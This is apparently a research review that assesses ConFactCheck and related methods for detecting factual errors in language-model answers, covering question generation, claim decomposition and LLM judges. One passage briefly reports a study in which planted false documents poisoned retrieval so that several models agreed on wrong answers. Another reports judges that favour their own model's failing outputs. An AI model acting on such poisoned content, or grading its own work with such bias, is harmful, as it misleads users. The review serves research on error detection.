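Checking a text against a document can reveal an error that every available model makes. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, checks each one against a reliable source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. If a text says Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, the source supports two of the three dates, so the score is 2/3. The check can also identify 2006 as the wrong date, even if the model would repeat it every time.

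SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, replaces the fixed source with web search. A language model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, writes search queries, reads the results and decides whether they support the fact. This covers recent events and subjects without an encyclopedia article. However, it takes several model calls and searches per fact, and the web contains many of the same falsehoods as the model's training data.

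In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, checking sentences against the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article detected entirely made-up ones better than checking them against 20 samples from the model. A checker that could search the whole article might do better still.

Retrieval can also make answers unstable. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages before they answered, which they found with BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. More answers were both correct and stable. But some errors that had been the same for every wording of a question now changed with the wording, because different paraphrases retrieved different passages. The benchmarks were built from Wikipedia, which favours retrieval, and the models used the passages to write answers, not to check finished ones. A checker that searches for evidence would have the same problem,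 because its verdict on a fact could depend on how it phrases the query.

A checker also needs a rule for claims for which it finds no supporting passage. Marking these claims false would penalise any true but obscure facts among them, which are the hardest to look up, and marking them true would let invented details through. A third label, such as "not found", avoids both mistakes but leaves the user to investigate.

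Using several models with retrieval doesn't make the evidence independent if the models all read the same passages. In *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agreement between models from three developers reached 0.96 on questions for which someone had planted false documents, and nearly all the answers were wrong. For a disputed fact, a second source with a different origin is therefore more useful than a second model reading the first source.

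## Whether isolated questions test the original claim

A checker that looks a fact up or asks the model for it again must first turn part of a long answer into something that makes sense alone. ConFactCheck turns it into a short question, which the model answers without seeing the original text. This works only if the question is about the same fact as the original sentence, since otherwise a mismatch is no evidence against the original claim. The model must also answer the question at least as well alone as it did in the long answer, or the new version of the fact may be the wrong one.

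### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) is the source of Gupta and colleagues' idea that a model answers questions more accurately when they are asked separately. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and then writes a corrected answer. In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston.

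Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the check questions in one prompt that also contains the original answer. The two-step version puts all the questions into a new prompt without the original answer, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt. The factor+revise version adds a prompt that compares each new answer with the original text.

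The table gives the percentage of listed names that belonged on the list and, for biographies, the percentage of facts that a source supported.

| Version | People born in a city | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | – |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the original answer helped on all three tasks, probably because a model tends to repeat an error in its prompt. Giving each question its own prompt made no clear difference. The two-step version did better on one list task and slightly worse on the other, and each task had only about 55 questions. On biographies, the largest gain came from the explicit comparison, which the judge does in ConFactCheck.

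The checks also removed some correct names. On the city lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

In the paper's best-known comparison, only about 17% of the names in the city lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. This is weaker evidence for isolated questions than it looks, because the check questions were also easier. "Name some politicians born in New York" requires the model to go from a place to people, while "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" requires it to go from a person to a place. ConFactCheck generates questions in both directions. From a sentence saying that Clinton was born in Chicago, it could generate "Where was Clinton born?" but also "Who was born in Chicago?", which has millions of right answers.

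The form of the question matters too. On the Wikipedia categories, precision in the factored version was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact in a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. ConFactCheck's use of open questions therefore seems right.

### Short and long questions in SLAQ

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduces SLAQ, a test that makes a fairer comparison because it asks for the same fact in both a short question and a long one. It covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them widely read and half obscure. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asks for all five facts, and the researchers checked them by hand. Sixteen open models with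 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the 3,000 short and 600 long questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the short questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. These results support asking about facts separately, especially those that come late in an answer.

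Some of the drop may have other causes. The later questions may be harder, but ul Islam and colleagues don't report short-question accuracy by position, which would show whether they are. Long answers also lose a point for every fact they leave out. These omissions don't affect a fact checker, which can only ask about facts that the answer states.

The paper also describes a momentum effect, in which a model was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, compared with a baseline of 30%. An error early in an answer could make later errors more likely, and asking questions separately would remove that influence. But the same pattern would appear if some topics were easier than others.

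The evidence on agreement between the two forms is less favourable. For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of facts were either right in both forms or wrong in both. Every model had more facts wrong in both forms than right in both, by between 1 and 51 percentage points. With 75% agreement, a 1-point gap would mean that about 37% of facts were right in both forms and 38% were wrong in both, and a 51-point gap would mean about 12% and 63%.

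SLAQ counts two wrong answers as agreeing even if they differ. In the paper's example, the First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE, and a short answer of 264 to 243 BCE agrees with a long answer of 264 to 241 AD because both are wrong. ConFactCheck's judge should mark these answers as a mismatch and so catch the error. The share of facts that are wrong in both answers is therefore an upper limit on the errors that could pass the check.

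An example with 100 facts from long answers and a judge that makes no mistakes shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented but fall within SLAQ's range.

| Long answer | Short answer | Facts | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 25 | True fact passes |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | True fact flagged |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | Error caught |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | Error caught only if the wrong answers differ |

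The check catches 17 of the 67 errors (25%) if the two wrong answers are always the same, and all 67 if they always differ. SLAQ's published scores don't show where a real model would fall between these limits.

Marking errors also affect the 75% agreement figure. Gemini agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of facts in long ones. If its mistakes in the two forms were independent, about 12% of the pairs that truly agree would appear to disagree, and the true agreement would be closer to 83%.

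Ul Islam and colleagues then examined four small Qwen models to see which internal components mattered most for each answer. They measured overlap as the number of components that the short and long answers shared, divided by the number that either used. Overlap averaged 0.32 for facts that the model got right in both forms and 0.27 for facts it got right in only one. Even when both answers were right, the model seems to have produced them differently. A short question is therefore a partly separate test of the fact. This makes it useful as a check, but the model can also get it wrong when the original sentence was right.

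SLAQ's short questions are also better than the ones a checker usually has, because people reviewed them and the prompt named the topic. In ConFactCheck, a small T5 model writes the questions, nobody reviews them, and the prompt contains only the question.

### Argentina's win in 2022

The hypothetical example in the appendix to the ConFactCheck paper shows how a badly written question can cause a false flag. The user asks who won the FIFA World Cup in 2022, and a true sentence about Argentina's win scores 2/3. In the table, 1 marks a flagged fact.

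| Key fact | Question | New answer | Mark after matching | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA World Cup | Which tournament did Argentina win in 2022? | FIFA World Cup | 0 | 0 |
| Argentina | Who won the FIFA World Cup in 2022? | Argentina | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup? | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | 1 | 1 |

The question about the year fails because only the year distinguished this tournament from Argentina's other two wins. The question writer left the year out to avoid giving away the answer, so the question had three right answers, and the model gave all of them.

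A better question would replace the year with another detail that fits only one tournament, such as "In what year did Argentina win its third FIFA World Cup?" The answer, 2022, matches the original sentence. However, that sentence doesn't mention that this was Argentina's third win, so the question generator would have to supply the detail itself. A small T5 model might get it wrong, which would introduce a new error.

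This change would lower the sentence's score from 2/3 to 1/3. The flag on Argentina would stay, because it comes from the probability test and the question behind it already has a single answer. That flag may be an error in the appendix, which describes the marks as unchanged at this step although one has changed.

Another fix is to skip checking facts that the user supplied. The tournament and the year come from the user's question, so the model added only "Argentina". But the isolated question for "Argentina" is then identical to the user's question. For short answers like this one, isolating the fact is no better than repeating the question, unless the user's question might contain a mistake.

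### How questions go wrong

The Argentina question is one of several kinds of failure.

| Problem | Original claim | Isolated question | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | A White House office building was named after President Eisenhower | Who was the building named after? | The model has to guess which building |
| Several right answers | The Royalists were a main faction in the English Civil War | What was a main faction in the English Civil War? | "Parliamentarians" is also right |
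| Change over time | In 2026, France had 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments | What is the population of France? | The model may give an older or broader figure |
| False premise | Argentina won the World Cup in Berlin in 2006 | Where did Argentina win the World Cup in 2006? | "Berlin" matches, although Italy won |
| Untested relation | Italy won the 2006 final because France had a player sent off | Who won the 2006 final? | "Italy" matches, but nothing tests the reason |

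Gupta and colleagues report that their T5 model can produce the question about the building. They suggest that a much larger model could write better questions, but they expect it to be slow and expensive without improving the results much.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Don't You Know?* that vague questions and questions with several right answers cause opposite problems. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They then tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1.

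When a question has several right answers, a model that has learned them all divides its probability among them, so its answers vary as if it were guessing. With four equally likely right answers, an original answer drawn at temperature 1 would match a low-temperature repeat only a quarter of the time, even though both would be true. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All the other measures also scored lower on questions with several right answers.

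When a question was vague, the models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They answered one interpretation with apparent confidence. Drawing more samples doesn't reliably expose a vague question, because all the answers may follow the same interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, the method marks a true claim as a mismatch with high confidence.

Goloburda and colleagues also had GPT-5 rewrite questions with several right answers so that each had only one. They gave it the original question, the full list of right answers and the target answer, and told it to add a detail that ruled out the other answers without naming the target. Human annotators checked the results against web searches, rewrote some and dropped those that were too hard to convert. ConFactCheck's question writer is given only the sentence and the key fact, so it has no list of other answers to rule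 out.

False premises are harder to avoid because an error in a sentence carries over into the questions about its other facts. The false sentence about Berlin has four key facts: Argentina, the World Cup, Berlin and 2006. Only the question about the winner leaves out "Argentina", so that question is most likely to expose the error. If the model accepts the false premise in the other three, the sentence scores 1/4 and would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

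An error in a question can also make a true fact look false. In the White House example, the building's name was right but its construction year, 1952, was wrong. Asked which office building dates from 1952, the model could name a different building, and the method would then flag the correct name.

Some claims contain no useful key fact. "It is safe to take this drug during pregnancy" has no name, date or number to tag, although a mistake could hurt someone. The program would write no questions for that sentence, so the sentence's score, an average over zero facts, would be undefined. Such claims may be common. Ul Islam and colleagues classified 1,929 of SLAQ's 3,000 facts as something other than named entities, such as definitions, properties and equations, though a tagger that marks numbers would still tag some of them.

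### Random words instead of names

If the choice of key facts mattered a lot, questions about random words should detect errors much worse than questions about names and dates. Gupta and colleagues tested this by picking random words from each sentence, matching the number of names the tagger had found there. They also chose words by part of speech. The figures are AUC-PR.

| Dataset and model | Random words | Parts of speech | Names, dates and numbers |
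|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama 3.1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen2.5 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| WebQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| WebQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Names and dates lead random words by only 0.01 on average, and on WebQA with Llama the random words do better.

There are three possible reasons. The answers are short, so a random word will often be part of a name anyway. The question writer is also given the whole sentence, so a question about a minor word can still involve the main claim. And the probability test can flag any matching answer if the model's probabilities suggest uncertainty, whichever word the question started from.

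In each case, the method would measure how well the model handles questions about the topic in general more than whether it can reproduce one particular fact. That may be enough to rank whole answers by risk, which is what these scores measure, but not to show that the phrase the program flags is the false one. The three question sets don't label individual facts, so they can't test ConFactCheck's claim to pinpoint errors.

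### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

Researchers who check text against outside sources have worked on the same problem, because a search query can lose context just as a question can. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, defends government regulations. A program might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete. But a checker could then find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false.

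"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" argues that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Its test is to write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the results. The same idea would work for regenerated facts. A program could ask both the short question and a longer one with all the context from the answer, and treat the short question as unreliable if the two answers differed. This would double the number of questions, and the longer question might repeat an error from the original text.

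Metropolitansky and Larson also built a tool called Claimify, which uses a language model in three stages:

1. It drops sentences, or parts of sentences, that make no checkable claim.
2. It looks for ambiguous wording and decides whether readers who saw the context would agree on the meaning. If they wouldn't, it leaves the whole sentence out.
3. It splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts any context it has added in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

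ConFactCheck has no equivalent of the second stage, so it writes a question even when the sentence is unclear. Leaving such a sentence unchecked and telling the user so would be better than flagging it because of a bad question.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), the source of the French population example, keeps context in a more structured way by storing each claim as a triple, such as (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with qualifiers attached, here the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. This suggests that a question should leave out the value being tested and keep every qualifier. "What was the population of France in 2026, excluding overseas departments?" tests the original claim much better than the same question without those qualifiers.

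Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with RefChecker, which uses plain triples, and VeriScore, which writes full sentences. Each method split 200 long GPT-4 answers into claims. A language model then judged what percentage of the claims were faithful to the text and what percentage made sense on their own.

| Method | Faithful to the text | Makes sense alone |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 92.9 | 91.3 |
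| VeriScore | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| TriQua | 98.5 | 95.4 |

A second judge ranked the methods in the same order on both measures. VeriScore's sentences most often make sense alone, but they sometimes include information that wasn't in the original. Adding context may therefore lead the checker to test a claim that the model never made.

Splitting claims into parts isn't always worthwhile either. On a set of short claims that came with evidence, checking each claim whole had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. One reason is that TriQua rejects a whole claim if it rejects any part. ConFactCheck averages its marks instead, which is less strict but can let a false sentence through, as with Berlin.

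*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model restore a sentence's context and identify relationships such as "because" before splitting it. A checklist then tests whether the pieces stand alone and still express the relationship. A checker that did this could ask why Italy won the 2006 final as well as who won it.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested whether turning claims into questions helps. The alternative was to compare each claim with several new answers to the user's original prompt, much as SelfCheckGPT does with its entailment classifier. This did as well as or better than the question-based method. It also avoids most of the failures above, because it needs no questions and each new answer has its own context.

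The result is weaker evidence against ConFactCheck than it seems, because Bouchard and colleagues compared the answers to each question only with one another. If the original text gave the year as 2006 and every new answer gave 2022, the new answers would agree and the false claim would get a high confidence score. ConFactCheck compares the new answer with the original and would flag the year. A fair test would keep that comparison and change only whether the model gets a short question or the user's full prompt.

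## Whether a language model can judge that two facts match

ConFactCheck uses GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to compare the two short versions of a fact. A wrong verdict either flags a fact that the model reproduced or hides a contradiction, so even a well-written question is of little use if the judge compares the versions badly.

### What string matching misses

A program that compares characters rejects many pairs that a person would accept. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people judged 115 of 141 short answers to be correct, but exact matching against a list of reference answers rejected 48 of those 115, or 42%. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected 19 of the correct answers but accepted two of the wrong ones.

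Feng and colleagues then compared several methods on longer answers from older systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows each method's average error out of 100, counting both credit given to wrong answers and credit withheld from right ones.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 82 |
| Answer contains a reference | 6 | 28 |
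| BEM, a small model trained to match answers | 40 | 15 |
| LLM judge answering yes or no | 3 | 20 |

The LLM judge has the best balance. Some of the 20 points it didn't give to right answers weren't matching errors, because the human annotators looked up the facts, while the judge had only the reference list, which was sometimes incomplete or out of date.

### ConFactCheck's instructions to the judge

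Gupta and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether two facts refer to the same entity, concept or meaning, and to answer 0 for yes or 1 for no. They tell the judge to ignore small differences in wording and to accept partial names, aliases, synonyms and abbreviations, and they give five examples in the prompt.

| Original fact | Regenerated fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| President Donald J. Trump | Donald Trump | 0 |
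| Vancouver, British Columbia | Vancouver | 0 |
| five | 5 seasons | 0 |
| UCLA | University of California, Los Angeles | 0 |
| Microsoft | Apple | 1 |

Exact matching would reject all four matching pairs. But the only mismatch is obvious, and no example contains a wrong date, a wrong number or a list with one wrong item, which are the errors a fact checker most needs to catch.

Two of the rules also conflict. One requires the judge to accept pairs that differ in specificity, while another allows it to return 1 "only if clearly unrelated or ambiguous". If the original fact is "Vancouver" and the new one is "Canada", the judge could return 0 because they differ in specificity, or 1 because the pair is ambiguous. The word "clearly" causes another problem. An earlier rule requires a 1 for conflicting meanings, but 1985 and 1986 conflict without being clearly unrelated.

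To save calls, the program sends the judge all the pairs from an answer at once. The judge must return only a list of zeros and ones in the same order, with a value for every pair even when it is unsure. It doesn't see the questions or the sentences that the facts came from.

### Agreement with human raters

Gupta and colleagues compared the judge with one human rater, who marked every fact in 75 answers, 25 from each of their three question sets. The judge and the rater agreed on 89.7% of the facts from NQ-Open, 89.9% from WebQA and 93.2% from HotpotQA. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.78 and 0.85 on the three sets.

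At about 2.8 key facts per answer, each percentage is based on roughly 70 facts, so it could easily be off by seven points in either direction. The kappas imply that matches and mismatches were both common, so the judge couldn't have scored this well by always giving the same verdict. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were wrongly accepted pairs and how many were wrongly rejected ones, and these errors affect a fact checker very differently. They also used only one rater, so we can't tell how often two people would disagree. Two annotators who labelled 400 answers for Feng and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.74, although that sample deliberately included many difficult answers.

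Newer judges have done better on simple questions. Goloburda and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers when the question had one right answer and 99.3% when it had several. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, GPT-5 mini agreed with a panel of five annotators on 99 of 100 TriviaQA answers, and three leading models used as judges agreed with one another more than 97% of the time.

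Those judges were newer and also had an easier task. They compared an answer with a reference known to be right, and the prompts from Goloburda and colleagues also included the question and explicit rules for refusals, lists and aliases. The 98% and 99% figures therefore probably overstate how well a judge would do with ConFactCheck's bare pairs.

### Pairs that could go wrong

A judge can miss an error when one version of a fact is more specific than the other. Suppose an answer dates the 1986 World Cup final to 28 June 1986, one day too early, and the regenerated fact is "June 1986". Under the prompt's instructions, the judge should accept the pair because only the level of detail differs. The wrong day goes unchecked because the regenerated fact doesn't include a day.

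Two lists can partly overlap. If the new version names "Larry Page and Sergey Brin" as the founders of Google, an original that names only "Larry Page" is incomplete but not made up, while one that names "Larry Page and Steve Jobs" is half false. The prompt has no rule for either case. In both of the Argentina examples by Gupta and colleagues, lists that partly overlap get a 1, whether or not the original contains a wrong year.

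A small difference between two numbers can be rounding or a mistake. "64.5 million" and "65 million" could be the same population estimate, while "1985" and "1986" are different years. Telling which it is depends on how precise the number in the original sentence was meant to be, and the judge isn't given that sentence. The example that matches "five" with "5 seasons" also makes the judge more likely to fill in a missing unit, so it could match "5" with "5 million".

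The same name can refer to different things. In the Argentina example, the judge should accept "World Cup" and "FIFA World Cup" as a match. If the original sentence were about rugby, the two phrases would name different tournaments, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even the example in the prompt has this problem, because there is also a Vancouver in Washington state.

A refusal fits neither verdict, because it neither agrees with the original fact nor conflicts with it. If the original says that a building dates from 1952 and the model now answers "I don't know which building you mean", the judge will probably return 1, and the program will then treat a badly written question as evidence of a false date. This should happen more often with models that tend to decline to answer when they are unsure.

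Finally, the judge can return the values for a batch in the wrong order. The correct list for the three facts in the Argentina sentence is 0, 0, 1. If the judge returns 0, 1, 0, the sentence still scores 1/3, but the program flags the name of the tournament and passes the false year. Checking the length of the list would catch a missing value but not a swap. A biography with 40 key facts needs 40 values, which leaves more room for this mistake. If the batch covers several sentences, a swap can also move a flag from one sentence to another.

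Gupta and colleagues don't measure how often any of this happens. Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that LLM judges are particularly weak on partial matches. They ran four earlier graders twice on the same answers, and the graders were much less likely to repeat verdicts such as "coarser" or "partial" than verdicts of correct or incorrect. "Cannot judge" was also unstable, and 79% to 89% of the answers that received it were correct. A rule that counts every ambiguous pair as a mismatch could therefore flag mostly true facts.

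### When the judge knows a different answer

A judge can also fail on a pair that is easy to compare, because it learned a different answer in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by giving judges false reference answers. One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers replaced the right answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an American actor. The answer under test was also Bing Russell, so the judge should have accepted it, but GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and rejected the answer.

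The full experiment used about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open, SciQ, PopQA (general factual questions) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). The researchers made false references in two ways. For a random swap, they took an answer of the same type from another question, such as one person's name in place of another's. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only false references that conflicted with what the judges believed.

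GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the true answer and one giving the false answer. Pairing each sentence with each reference produced four cases, and 13 judges graded them all. The judges saw the question and decided whether the answer agreed with the reference. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on NQ-Open with random swaps.

| Reference | Answer under test | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
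|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Match | 94.5 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| True | False | No match | 98.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| False | True | No match | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| False | Same false answer | Match | 26.8 | 50.3 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did well except when the reference and the answer were false in the same way. GPT-4o rejected 73% of these matching pairs, and GPT-4.1 rejected half. When the swapped-in answer was plausible, they rejected only 29% and 19%, respectively, perhaps because a believable wrong answer conflicts less with what the judge has learned.

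The next table shows the overall drop in accuracy for random swaps, in percentage points, calculated by averaging the two rows with a true reference and the two with a false one.

| Judge | NQ-Open | PopQA | FreshQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
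| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges still have the problem, and within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones. But the problem may be small for today's leading models. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did far better than the ordinary one. Reasoning didn't fix the problem for the smaller Qwen3 4B, whose reasoning version still lost 40 points on SciQ.

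Three more results support the explanation that judges fall back on their own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference matched what they would have said. The drop was larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. On FreshQA, the drop was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

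Two versions of a fact can match and both be false. If a model wrongly writes 2006 and then regenerates 2006, the judge should return a match. A judge trained on the correct year might return a mismatch instead, and the program would flag an error that comparing the versions would miss. This is useful to the user, but the program is then checking facts against a second model, which has its own gaps and outdated information. If both versions correctly give this year's figure and the judge was trained on last year's, the same behaviour flags a true fact.

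ConFactCheck's scores would be harder to interpret if the judge used its own knowledge of the facts instead of only comparing the two versions. GPT-4.1 mini judged facts from Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it can probably get some facts right that they get wrong. Part of the detection could then come from the judge, even though Gupta and colleagues present the method as relying only on the checked model's own knowledge.

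The effect is probably small with their prompt, because the judge doesn't see the question. When it compares "1952" with "1952", it has no basis for deciding whether the year is correct. A batch gives it some clues, since a judge that sees "Argentina", "World Cup" and a list of years can guess the topic. Adding the question to the prompt would help the judge tell the two World Cups apart, but would also give it more opportunity to answer the question itself.

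### Whether judges favour their own model's text

A related concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate text from its own model too highly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing output if they had written it. The effect was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges on the instruction-following test, but it was much stronger on programming problems.

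Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no such effect in a different kind of task, where models picked between a description by a person and one by a model. In this reanalysis of 21,828 choices, models chose their own model's text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance (p = 0.14). The study could reliably have detected an effect of 3.4 points, so a smaller one remains possible.

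Neither study covers short facts. A name or date has almost no style for a judge to recognise, and when both versions come from the same model, the judge cannot favour one model's text over another's. The most likely problem is that a judge from the same model family would be too quick to decide that two facts match. ConFactCheck's main tests avoid this by using an OpenAI model to judge facts from Meta's and Alibaba's models. A company that uses one model to write, regenerate and judge facts would not have that protection.

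### Word overlap against the judge

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues replace the judge with a simple count of shared words. They split each version into words and calculate

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in original + words in regenerated fact)

The program treats the pair as a match if the F1 score passes a threshold. For example, "World Cup" has two words, "FIFA World Cup" has three, and they share two, so F1 = (2 × 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. The table gives the scores for pairs from the paper, ignoring punctuation.

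| Original | Regenerated | F1 | Should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup | FIFA World Cup | 0.80 | Yes |
| President Donald J. Trump | Donald Trump | 0.67 | Yes |
| Vancouver, British Columbia | Vancouver | 0.50 | Yes |
| UCLA | University of California, Los Angeles | 0 | Yes |
| 1978, 1986 and 2006 | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | 0.75 | No |

No threshold separates these pairs correctly. A threshold of 0.7 accepts the false list of years, while 0.8 rejects it but also rejects Trump, Vancouver and UCLA. Word overlap still had about the same detection scores as a judge (AUC-PR with Llama 3.1 8B), although these errors suggest it should do much worse.

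| Matching method | NQ-Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, threshold 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.791 | 0.550 |
| Word overlap, threshold 0.6 | 0.659 | 0.796 | 0.556 |
| Word overlap, threshold 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.800 | 0.570 |
| LLM judge, matching only | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| LLM judge, with probability test | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Word overlap is probably best compared with the judge used without the probability test. The model, question sets and measure are the same, and the appendix describes word overlap as a replacement for the matching step. The appendix doesn't state whether the probability test also ran, or whether the model used greedy or beam decoding. If the test did run, word overlap should be compared with the last row, where the judge leads by 0.03 to 0.09. If it didn't, word overlap at the strictest threshold is level with the judge or 0.01 ahead, a difference too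 small to mean much without error bars.

A tie between the two methods is plausible for facts this short. In their step-by-step example, Gupta and colleagues use another small model to cut both versions down to the essential phrase before matching, which removes much of the variation in wording that a judge is meant to handle. Many pairs must then be either identical or completely different, and both methods get those right.

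The scores for word overlap also rise as the threshold gets stricter, though only by 0.01 to 0.02, on all three question sets. This suggests that accepting loose matches lowers scores at least as much as rejecting good ones does. ConFactCheck prompts the judge to be lenient, and a stricter prompt might have scored higher.

These scores rank whole answers, so they don't show that word overlap is good enough for flagging single facts. It could flag "UCLA" because the model wrote out the name in another version, and an editor would quickly lose patience with such false alarms. But because the scores tied, the published results give little evidence for using the judge, the only part of the method that needs a commercial model.

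### A hypothetical error budget

An example with invented numbers shows how much the judge's mistakes could matter. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 facts, 200 of them wrong. When the model regenerates the facts, it repeats 60% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones.

| Original fact | New version agrees | New version differs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 80 |
| Right | 720 | 80 |

A perfect judge flags the 160 facts in the last column. Half of them are wrong, so precision is 50%, and they include 80 of the 200 wrong facts, so recall is 40%. A judge that gets 10% of matching pairs and 10% of differing pairs wrong flags 72 of the 80 wrong facts that changed and 12 of the 120 that didn't. It also flags 72 of the 80 right facts that changed and 72 of the 720 that didn't. The next table adds other kinds of judge.

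| Judge | Wrong facts flagged | Right facts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong on 2% of all pairs | 81 | 93 | 40% | 47% |
| Wrong on 10% of all pairs | 84 | 144 | 42% | 37% |
| Accepts 10% of mismatches, no other errors | 72 | 72 | 36% | 50% |
| Rejects 10% of matches, no other errors | 92 | 152 | 46% | 38% |

The 10% judge has slightly higher recall than the perfect one, but only because it flags a few repeated errors by accident. It also raises 64 more false alarms. An editor would have to read 228 flagged facts to find 84 errors, instead of 160 to find 80.

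The judge lowers precision almost entirely by wrongly rejecting matches, because true facts that the model reproduces are by far the largest group. Humans who checked ConFactCheck's judge disagreed with it on 7% to 10% of facts, close to the 10% assumed here. The judge would be a major source of false alarms if most of those disagreements were matches it wrongly rejected, but would hardly affect precision if most were mismatches it wrongly accepted.

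A better judge can't raise recall much, since even a perfect one misses all 120 repeated errors. A judge that used its own knowledge to reject half of those errors and made no other mistakes would raise recall to 70% and precision to 64%. The consistency check would seem much better, although the model's consistency hadn't changed.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to use only the reference. Lee and colleagues tried this and three other prompts with GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reference was false.

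| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
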